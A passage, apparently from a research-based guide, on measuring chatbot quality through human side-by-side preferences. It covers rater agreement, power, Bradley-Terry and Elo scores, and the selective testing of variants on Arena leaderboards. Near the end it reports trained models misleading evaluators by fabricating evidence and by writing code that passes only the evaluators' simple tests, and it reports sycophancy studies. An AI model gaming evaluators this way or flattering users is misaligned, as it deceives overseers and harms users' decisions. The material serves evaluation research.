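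Honest people can also be suspected of using AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. They relied most on an AI-like style and unusually fast work as signs. About 39% of the 44 rejected submissions and 16% withheld payment, based on evidence that the paper describes as unreliable. Xu and Malkin paid everyone. The company also pays everyone, but leaves suspect answers out of the main analysis.

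### Comparing whole conversations

Suppose a user writes, "Help me complain to my landlord about the boiler." Version A's reply is a question about how long the boiler has been broken, and version B's is a finished letter. The user would naturally reply "two weeks" to A and "make it firmer" to B, so the two conversations differ after one exchange.

One solution is to send identical messages to both versions, as HUMAINE did. The follow-ups can be slightly artificial, but each version keeps its own history, so evaluators can see how a whole conversation develops.

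Meta's evaluators instead judge the two answers after every message. The computer then keeps one of the answers at random, and both versions reply to the next message from this shared history. In Anthropic's 2022 interface, the conversation continued from the answer the worker preferred. That feels more natural, but if B won the first round, the second round would build on B's answer, perhaps in a style that suited B. Meta's method gives neither version this advantage, but people sometimes have to continue from an answer they disliked.

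Random continuation can also hide faults that develop gradually. After three exchanges, the chance that B wrote all three earlier replies is only one in eight. If B agrees with the user a little more each time, A's replies will keep interrupting the build-up, and evaluators may never see it. Sending identical messages is better for finding faults like that.

A third option is to fix the earlier conversation in advance and judge only the last reply. NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer3, using its own selection of models to rewrite the assistant's earlier replies. The resulting conversations could be unnatural, though a check of about a hundred suggested this was rare. Fixed histories are easy to reuse, but evaluators can't use them to judge how well a version steers a conversation.

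The company uses Meta's method for short conversations and identical messages for long ones, where it worries most about B's warmth.

### Measuring agreement

Before launch, Meta's evaluators preferred each new version to the previous one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. With margins this small, it matters a lot whether two people shown the same pair of answers would choose the same one.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two evaluators give the same verdict. It looks better than it should because people also agree by luck. Chance-corrected agreement removes the part that luck would explain. The most common version for two people is Cohen's kappa:

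kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two evaluators judge the same 100 pairs. The first chooses B 60 times and the second chooses B 70 times. They both choose B on 50 pairs and both choose A on 20, so raw agreement is 70%. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would both have picked B 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time and both picked A 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

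Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every case gets the same verdict. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how models use remembered preferences, two people agreed 97.75% of the time, slightly less than the 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.010. Their agreement that almost everything was fine is no evidence that they could agree on the exceptions. The company's question about risky plans is likely to have the same problem, since most pairs won't contain one.

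The amount of agreement expected by chance depends on how often evaluators use each label, so any assumption about those frequencies needs checking. *SocialArena* (2026) had three people label each comparison with one of four options, and all three agreed 39.18% of the time. If they had guessed evenly among the four labels, all three would have agreed only 6.25% of the time. But if they hardly ever used two of the labels and guessed evenly between the others, they would have agreed about 25% of the time, which is much closer to the observed rate.

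Published studies mostly report moderate agreement on which answer is better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.428. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% raw agreement among its human annotators and compares this with a range of 60% to 75%. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers would correspond to a kappa of 0.26 if both answers were equally popular.

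HelpSteer3's much higher agreement figure, 0.89, is a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between "slightly better" and "better" as much smaller than one between opposite extremes. More importantly, the team calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair and removing pairs on which even those three were far apart. The figure therefore describes the cleaned dataset and can't be used to predict how often two new evaluators would agree.

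### Meta's three-reviewer experiment

Nie's team tested how much disagreement among evaluators can obscure the accuracy of reward models, which predict the answer people will prefer. They took pairs of answers from user traffic and had three people independently judge each pair on how engaging the answers were. They then trained reward models and checked their predictions, first against one randomly chosen verdict per pair and then on only the pairs where all three people agreed.

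Training on the unanimous pairs raised the accuracy of a reward model that scored each answer separately by 4.02 points on the unanimous test, from 66.84% to 70.86%, but left its accuracy on single verdicts almost unchanged, at 59.01% before and 59.02% after. A second type of model, which read both answers together, gained 5.8 points on unanimous verdicts and 1.5 on single ones.

Noise in evaluators' choices makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a single evaluator's choice matches the group's settled preference 75% of the time (all numbers here are invented), and a reward model improves from 70% to 80% at predicting that preference. Measured against single choices, its accuracy rises only from 60% to 65%, half the real gain, because it is marked wrong whenever it is right and the evaluator isn't.

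The noise did much less harm in training. Models trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair scored 70.96% on the unanimous test, about the same as models trained only on unanimous pairs. With enough examples, the errors seem largely to cancel out. Nie and colleagues caution that they tested engagement, which is subjective, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

Counting only unanimous pairs can also mislead a release decision. Suppose the company gets three verdicts on each of 1,000 pairs. B wins 260 of the 400 unanimous pairs, or 65%, and wins 300 of the other 600 by majority. B's overall share is 56%, which is closer to what users would experience, because they will also ask questions on which people disagree. The company can use the 65% to confirm a real difference, but it shouldn't advertise it as B's win rate.

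### Error or taste

Disagreement between evaluators can be a fault in the data or a real difference in taste, depending on what they disagree about. In the study of research reports, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. If two lawyers disagree about whether a law is still in force, at least one is wrong, but two readers who prefer different accounts of a painting may both be reporting their preferences accurately.

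*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns against treating all disagreement as noise. Three verdicts per pair are too few to distinguish noise from real differences in preference. Suppose 60% of users prefer B's answer and 40% prefer A's. Three randomly chosen users will be unanimous 28% of the time, which would wrongly suggest a consensus. About 35% of the time, most of the three will favour A's answer, even though it is less popular overall. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many more judgements for each pair of answers to open-ended questions, so that researchers could see how opinion was divided as well as which answer won.

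The company can roughly separate disagreements caused by error from those caused by taste. It shows some evaluators the same pair of answers a week later, and those who reverse their choice were probably careless or had no real preference. When evaluators disagree about a fact, it shows them the evidence. Someone who changes their mind on learning that a dose was wrong had made an error, while someone who knows both answers are correct and still prefers the shorter one has a different taste.

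The company then treats the answers differently depending on the question. If a pharmacist finds a dangerous dose in a reply and can point to a source, that judgment overrides any number of crowdworkers who liked the reply. On tone, the company keeps every vote and lets no evaluator overrule another.

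## Turning choices into scores and rankings

Suppose B wins 460 of the company's first 1,000 comparisons, A wins 400, and 140 are judged "no difference". The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons a version wins, counting each tie as half a win. B's win rate is (460 + 70) ÷ 1,000, or 53%.

The company can estimate the sampling error in this figure by scoring each comparison 1 if B wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if B loses. These scores have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 0.463. Dividing that by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of about 1.46 percentage points, which is roughly how far a sample of this size tends to land from the true rate. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 50.1% to 55.9%. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain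 the true rate.

The interval lies just above 50%, so by the usual standard B has won.

### Several judgements from one person

That calculation treats the 1,000 comparisons as separate pieces of evidence. But suppose 100 evaluators made ten each. Someone who likes warm replies will tend to pick B again and again, so their tenth choice tells the company less than a first choice from somebody new. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is 0 if one person's choices are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each person always makes the same choice. The variance of the win rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

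design effect = 1 + (judgements per person − 1) × correlation

With ten judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 1,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of 1.9, and the interval widens to about 49% to 57%. Because the interval now includes 50%, the company can no longer rule out that people have no preference or slightly prefer A.

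Nobody knows the correlation in advance, but the bootstrap avoids having to estimate it. A computer draws 100 evaluators at random from the original 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates B's win rate from all their judgements. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of these win rates shows how uncertain the original one is. If many people judge the same few prompts, the company has to resample the prompts as well. Otherwise, many judgements of one prompt that happens to suit B would be treated as independent evidence.

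### How many comparisons are enough

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. If B's true win rate is 53%, a test with 1,000 independent comparisons has only about 54% power. With ten judgements per person and the correlation above, power falls to about 32%, so the company would miss this improvement about two times out of three.

Developers commonly aim for 80% power. For comparisons without ties, the number needed is roughly

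n = (1.4 ÷ distance from 50%)²

Detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by d takes about (1.4 ÷ d)² decisive comparisons. The 1.4 is (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5, where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single win-or-lose result. Detecting 53% against 50% therefore takes (1.4 ÷ 0.03)², or about 2,200 comparisons. Halving the difference to 1.5 points quadruples the number to about 8,700. Detecting the smallest of Meta's pre-launch margins, a 50.2% win rate, would take about 490,000.

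Recruiting more people helps more than asking the same people for more judgements. If the company's 600 crowdworkers each judge five pairs, the design effect is 1.4, and the 3,000 comparisons give as much information as about 2,140 independent ones. If ties are as common as before, power is about 85%. Having 300 people judge ten pairs each would keep total pay the same but lower power to about 73%.

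Checking the interval after every 100 comparisons and stopping once it excludes 50% can save money, but it raises the risk of a false winner. If A and B were equally good, ten such checks would produce a false winner about 19% of the time, instead of 5% with a single check, because random variation could push the interval away from 50% at any of them.

Some methods allow constant checking. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses one based on betting. An imaginary bettor starts with one dollar and bets part of it on B in every comparison. If people have no preference, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 40 dollars is at most 1 in 40. A second bettor does the same for A. The test ends when either has 40 dollars, so the total risk of a false winner is at most 5% no matter how often anyone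 checks the results.

If B's true rate were 53% and the bettor staked the best amount, this would take about 2,000 comparisons on average, a small saving. If the rate were 60%, it would take fewer than 200. The Google-led team also had a language model pick prompts likely to produce a clear preference, then weighted the results so they still represented the original mix of prompts. Its method ranked sets of models with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. A company with only two nearly equal versions could not get most of that saving.

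### From win rates to scores

A win rate is enough for two versions, but not for a large field. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covered 427 models, which make about 91,000 possible pairs. The Bradley-Terry model replaces all those win rates with one score per model:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two models' scores. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a larger gap moves the prediction further from 50%. Software searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions, so the software holds one score or the average at a fixed value.

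The formula also predicts the result for two models that nobody has compared directly, because odds multiply along a chain. If X beats Y at odds of 2 to 1 and Y beats Z at 3 to 2, X should beat Z at 3 to 1, or 75% of the time.

Arena presents its scores on the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. On that scale,

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^−(gap ÷ 400))

This is the same curve in different units, where one unit of s equals about 174 points. B's win rate of 53% corresponds to a lead of 21 points. The interval, which allows for repeated judgements by the same people, runs from 7 points behind A to 49 points ahead.

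Elo updates ratings after each vote, while Bradley-Terry fits all the votes at once. Under Elo, each result changes a rating by K × (result − expected result), where K is a chosen constant. Recent games count for more, which suits chess players who improve or decline. A model that stays the same doesn't need this weighting, and under Bradley-Terry the order of its votes doesn't matter. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), Arena began with Elo and saw "considerable variability" in the ratings. The team tried averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the votes before switching to Bradley-Terry. People still often call Arena's scores Elo ratings.

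The formula can also include terms for influences other than quality. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each influence so that extra wins due to position or familiarity would not raise a model's score. Developers use the same technique to adjust for style.

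### Reading a current table

凤凰网 published the top of Arena's text ranking for 23 to 29 November 2026 with intervals and vote counts. The last column below shows the formula's result for the gap between each model and the leader.

| Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
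| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |

The leader is 15 points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder, so it should win about 52 of every 100 head-to-head comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 4,200 head-to-head votes, not counting ties.

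Claude Fable 5 is two points ahead of its successor, Fable 5.2. A two-point gap means a win rate of 50.3%, and confirming it would take about 237,000 decisive votes. The table therefore gives little or no reason to think that Arena's voters prefer either model.

Readers are often too cautious, calling two models tied whenever their intervals overlap. The intervals for Gemini 4 Carbon (1517 to 1537) and Muse Wonder (1506 to 1518) overlap slightly. If their errors are roughly independent, the uncertainty in the difference is the square root of 10² + 6², or about 12 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is therefore 15 ± 12 points, a range that excludes zero.

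Ranks are less certain than scores because many models are close together. Arena publishes a range of plausible ranks for each model, and in another November table the ninth-placed model could have been anywhere from fourth to twentieth. A model's rank can also change when its score barely does. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was second with 1505 points in 凤凰网's table for early September, but seventh with 1503 by late November because better models had joined.

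### What to do with ties

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, as the company did. This moves every win rate closer to 50%, which narrows the gaps between scores. If the company had dropped its 140 ties instead, B would have won 460 of 860 comparisons, or 53.5%, and its lead would have been 24 points rather than 21.

Dropping ties also widens score gaps on a real leaderboard. In Arena's November tables, the leader was 23 points ahead of sixth place with ties and 28 points ahead without them. The leader's interval also widened, from ±10 to ±13, because dropping ties left 3,309 of its 4,273 votes. Scores are comparable only if ties were handled the same way when calculating them.

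Davidson's model, published in 1970, treats a tie as a third outcome:

- chance that i wins: proportional to e^(d/2)
- chance that j wins: proportional to e^(−d/2)
- chance of a tie: proportional to ν

Here d is the score gap and ν measures how readily people call a tie. In the running example, d is 0.14, or 24 points, and ν is 0.33. Because the model separates the two, if the company's next pair of versions produced more ties, it could see whether B's lead had shrunk or people had found the answers harder to tell apart.

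### Scores for closely related versions

Bradley-Terry scores are least accurate for the comparison a developer usually cares about, a new version of a model against the old one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula's predictions on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. The two models' results against opponents they shared implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

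The researchers then estimated how much more decisive votes between related models were in general. Compared with votes between unrelated models, the log odds were 1.37 times as large for versions of one model, 1.26 times for different sizes in one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same developer. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% chance of winning to 57%, and a 70% chance to 76%.

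The economist Gérard Debreu described a similar effect in 1960, using recordings of music. People choosing between a symphony and a jazz album follow their own tastes, so their choices are split. If they choose between two recordings of the same symphony, their taste in music no longer matters, and most may agree on the better performance. Two versions of one language model also behave alike in most ways, so evaluators have only a few differences to judge. Arena votes from 2025 support this explanation, since similarity in wording predicted the effect better than whether the models belonged to the same family. When comparing closely related versions, people tended either to see no difference, with ties in 44% of votes against 35% for unrelated models, or to agree on which answer was better.

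The size of the effect is uncertain. It shrinks from 1.37 to 1.19 if ties count as half wins, as Arena counts them. In the smaller set of votes from 2025, it was 1.23, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.37. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard's order, and Bakshi's team could not establish that the correction improved head-to-head predictions for newly released models.

The error is small for versions as close as A and B. If their leaderboard scores implied that B would win 53% of the time, multiplying the difference between the scores by 1.37 would raise that to 54%. The company can avoid the error by comparing A and B directly instead of subtracting one leaderboard score from the other.

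### Preferences that go in circles

The formula also assumes that preferences fit a single ranking. Suppose the engineers build a third version, C, and people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these results. Bradley-Terry would give all three versions the same score and predict 50% for every pair, wrongly suggesting that people had no preferences.

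In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) warn that cycles can bias a ranking and offer a framework that lets the developer choose another kind of score, such as a model's average win rate against all the others. An average win rate is easy to understand and needs no assumption about how preferences relate to one another, but it depends on which opponents are included. Adding five weak models that model A beats easily and model B beats narrowly would raise A's average relative to B's, even if people prefer B to A. Some voting rules don't use a single score.

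Cycles don't seem to matter much on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that can represent cycles predicted unseen votes hardly any better than Bradley-Terry. A company with three candidates can check for a cycle by testing all three pairs, though this takes more comparisons.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang and colleagues showed in 2026 that removing a small number of votes could change which models ranked at the top of a leaderboard. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the test to adding and reversing votes. They estimated how strongly each vote affected the scores, changed the most influential votes first, then refitted the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine was enough to change the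 top model.

The rankings are less fragile than these numbers suggest. The researchers picked the votes that would affect the ranking most, and changing votes at random barely moved it. A leader that falls after losing five votes was also nearly tied with the runner-up. When the researchers required the new leader's interval to lie entirely above the old one's, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. The problem also occurs outside language models. Removing 24 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team in a ranking of basketball teams.

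When two models have close scores, someone who wants to cheat can reverse their ranking by adding very few votes for one of them. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

The company can apply the same test to its own result. If two of the 460 votes for B had gone to A, the original interval would have started at 49.9% instead of 50.1%. The result is too weak to base a release on, because two votes could have moved the lower end of the interval below 50%.

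### Testing many variants and publishing the best

All the intervals so far assume that the developer reports whatever the test finds. Suppose instead that a developer submits 27 equally good private variants to Arena, each with a true score of 1500 and enough votes for an interval of ±20 points. (A model with 1,373 votes in Arena's November table without ties had an interval of ±19.) Chance alone will raise the highest of the 27 scores to about 1520 on average. The expected highest score is about 1506 with two variants and about 1516 with ten.

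The developer gains 20 points by publishing only the best score, without improving any model. In the late November table, 20 extra points would lift the eighth-placed model to second.

Variants differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score tends to find a better model. But that score will be too high on average, because a variant is more likely to come first if it was lucky as well as good. Testing the chosen variant again and using only the new votes corrects this. The same applies to tests inside a company. If engineers try five candidates and name the winner B, they need new comparisons to measure how good B is.

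*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that this kind of selection on Arena had benefited a few developers, who could test several variants privately and retract scores they did not want. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and one public model then took second place. The paper also found that Arena put proprietary models into more battles than open ones and removed fewer of them from the site.

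### The Llama 4 episode

Besides the selection problem, the Llama 4 model that did well on Arena was different from the one people could download. In a statement on 8 April 2025, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena identified the tested model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customized to appeal to voters, and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public inspection, added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site and promised to revise its rules.

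The difference between the two versions was large. The downloadable Maverick now ranks 260th of 427 models. Most of the models above it are newer, but it is also slightly below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released the year before. Even a perfectly accurate score for the experimental version would have misled anyone who planned to use the released one.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena, then called LMArena, rejected much of the criticism. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that any developer may submit as many public and private variants as the site has capacity for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more models. It also disputes a claim that submitting the same model twice could produce substantially different scores. The scores in that example were 1069 ± 27 and 1054 ± 18/22, where the second interval extends 18 points on one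 side and 22 on the other.

LMArena is right that chance can easily explain the 15-point difference, since the uncertainty is more than 30 points. But a developer who publishes the best of many scores exploits chance variation of this size. Giving every developer equal permission to submit variants doesn't solve this, because a small laboratory may have only one model to submit.

Arena has since changed its rules several times. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough fresh votes. A 2025 version of LMArena's policy kept public models in testing until they had 3,000 votes, or fewer if the interval was already narrow enough, and marked scores if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30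 April 2026) has no ten-model threshold and sets the minimum at 1,000 votes. An interval based on 1,000 votes is about 1.7 times as wide as one based on 3,000, so a model is more likely to rank first by chance.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as stored in October 2026, still lets developers test several variants. If a model appears on Arena shortly before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. This rule addresses mismatches like the one with Llama 4.

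The rule on fresh votes reduces the selection problem but may not remove it. Suppose a variant's score is 20 points too high after 1,000 private votes, and the variant then collects 3,000 fresh votes that are accurate on average. If Arena combines them all, the score will be about 5 points too high. The policy does not require Arena to discard the earlier votes, although Arena can do so. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

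Some models appear in more battles than others, so Arena's policy is to reweight the votes to keep frequent appearances from biasing a model's score. Reweighting doesn't narrow the interval around the score of a model that appears rarely, so its rank remains less certain. In April 2026 the policy still gave new and leading models as examples of models that might appear more often. The October version describes sampling as typically uniform, with unspecified adjustments.

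Private testing also gives developers data. Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the companies that made them, to help them improve the models. A developer that tests more variants can therefore learn more about what Arena's visitors ask and like.

### Arena's customers

In September 2025, Arena opened a paid evaluation service that gives the laboratories it ranks detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users. Constantin reports that annualized revenue reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. Because the income depends on how much customers use the service, Arena has a financial reason to keep large developers testing.

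*Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note from the investor-research firm Sacra, counts more than 300 pre-release tests and argues that even the appearance of influence could damage public trust in the ranking. None of this is evidence that a customer has bought a higher score. Arena would also have a lot to lose by selling scores, since developers pay partly because others believe the results.

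Arena has published the software that calculates its ranking and releases part of its vote data, so outsiders can check how those votes become scores. But it sends the results for unreleased models privately to their developers. If a new model scores 1520, readers can't tell how much of that is due to luck unless Arena or the developer discloses how many variants the developer tested.

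## Correcting for length, style, confidence and flattery

The company can learn from a precise win rate that people chose B's answers more often, but not why. B writes fuller explanations in a warmer tone, and both could win votes without making its answers more accurate or more useful. Very small differences may be enough to decide a vote. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found more than 1,000 Arena prompts that contained only a greeting such as "hi there". The two replies were often almost the same, but voters still picked a winner 79% of the time.

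### Length, formatting and tone

Users of Scale AI's chat application sometimes see a second model's reply next to the one from the model they are using, with both models' names hidden, and choose between the two replies. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a reply won 67% of these comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the other, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

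Longer answers may also contain more of what people need. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of useful content, using 128,317 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. They had a language model score every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how much accuracy, length, formatting and tone each affected the votes.

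Accuracy mattered most overall. An answer that scored 7 would beat an otherwise identical one that scored 3 about 73% of the time. Among fairly accurate answers, however, length could matter more. A perfect answer would beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally accurate rival would win 60% of the time. These estimates depend on how reliable the accuracy scores are. A second model put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high), and mistakes in the scores would probably make voters seem to care less about accuracy than they do.

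People disagree more about formatting than about length. On average, an answer with a table would beat the same answer without one 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users preferred the version without the table. About 46% disliked emoji, while only 9% preferred shorter answers.

Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label the tone of chatbot replies. Very positive replies won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A tone can therefore win votes because the user wanted it.

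### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious while writing summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Crowdworkers from Prolific then marked the errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

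| Tone of the answer | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers got the order of the tones backwards. They reported the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone and acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges, but a gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for a few debatable cases to explain.

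In the newer Arena votes, a confident tone alone doesn't seem to help an answer win. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, with accuracy held equal, an assertive tone lowered an answer's chance of winning by about one percentage point, and a tentative tone lowered it by two or three. But their analysis covers only which answer people chose, so voters may still miss errors in confident answers.

### Training that raises approval but not accuracy

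When a developer trains a model on people's judgements, these weaknesses matter more because the model can learn to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that answered questions about long texts or wrote programs. In one version of the experiment, the reward model was trained on Arena votes.

The researchers recruited 35 people through the freelance site Upwork to judge the answers about texts. For each answer, they had three minutes to read the passage, the question, and the model's answer with its supporting argument, then decide whether the answer was right. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

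Training the model on the Arena-based reward raised people's approval of its answers about texts by 9.4 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more accurate. People accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7%. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little improvement in correctness, and the share of faulty programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points.

The models learned to mislead evaluators without being told to. The trained question-answering models cherry-picked or made up evidence for wrong answers. The programming model was rewarded in training for passing two simple tests, and evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests themselves. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones.

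These models were far smaller than current ones, so the size of the effect may be different today. The experiment still gives the company a reason to be more suspicious of side-by-side results if it trained B on the same kind of judgements, because B may have become better at winning the comparisons without otherwise improving.

### People's preference for agreement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or in their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 people in the US.

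In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the poster's behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

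Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. They also said they were more likely to return for similar advice, by about 13% in the live conversations. But people who had talked to the endorsing model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship.

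One of the experiments also varied whether the replies were warm or machine-like, and this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If B endorses bad decisions, making its tone cooler probably won't solve the problem.

The company also can't count on evaluators to notice sycophancy. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) found that participants called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models objective at the same rate. This is a weakness in the company's own form, which asks evaluators whether either answer went along with a mistake or a risky plan. Someone who has just described their own plan may be especially unlikely to see the problem, so the company has a second evaluator with no stake in the plan answer that question too.

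Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, so their result may partly reflect a dislike of disapproval. A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), included a neutral option. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

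The appeal of flattery seems to have limits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people talked through decisions with a standard chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. If anything, they liked the more sycophantic one less. This may be consistent with the results from Cheng's team, because ordinary chatbots are already very agreeable. The 11 models that Cheng's team tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Users may prefer that level of agreement to criticism without wanting more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that companies may already have tuned their models to the level users like.

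*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Arena's. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and many of the largest differences came where agreement was appropriate. Voters therefore don't always reward flattery, and a model isn't at fault for agreeing with a user who is right.

### How style control works

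Style control estimates how much a feature such as length affects votes, then calculates what the scores would be if both answers had the same amount of it. It does this by adding a term to the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena does for an answer's position:

log odds that i beats j = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + γ × (difference in length)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so 0 means an even contest. The new number, γ, is the advantage that comes with extra length. The software estimates γ and the models' scores together from the votes.

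Suppose B wins 53% of 2,000 comparisons without ties, and the longer answer is always longer by the same proportion (all numbers are invented):

- In 1,500 comparisons, B's answer is longer, and B wins 57%. The log odds are 0.28.
- In the other 500, A's answer is longer, and B wins 41%. The log odds are −0.36.

The first figure is B's lead plus the advantage of length, and the second is B's lead minus that advantage. Their average, −0.04, is B's lead at equal length, and half their difference, 0.32, is the advantage of length. At equal length, B would win about 49% of the time, so all of its apparent lead could come from writing more.

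LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method to Arena, using length, headings, bold text and lists as the features. It divided the difference in each feature by the total for the two answers, because 20 extra tokens are more noticeable when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for length.

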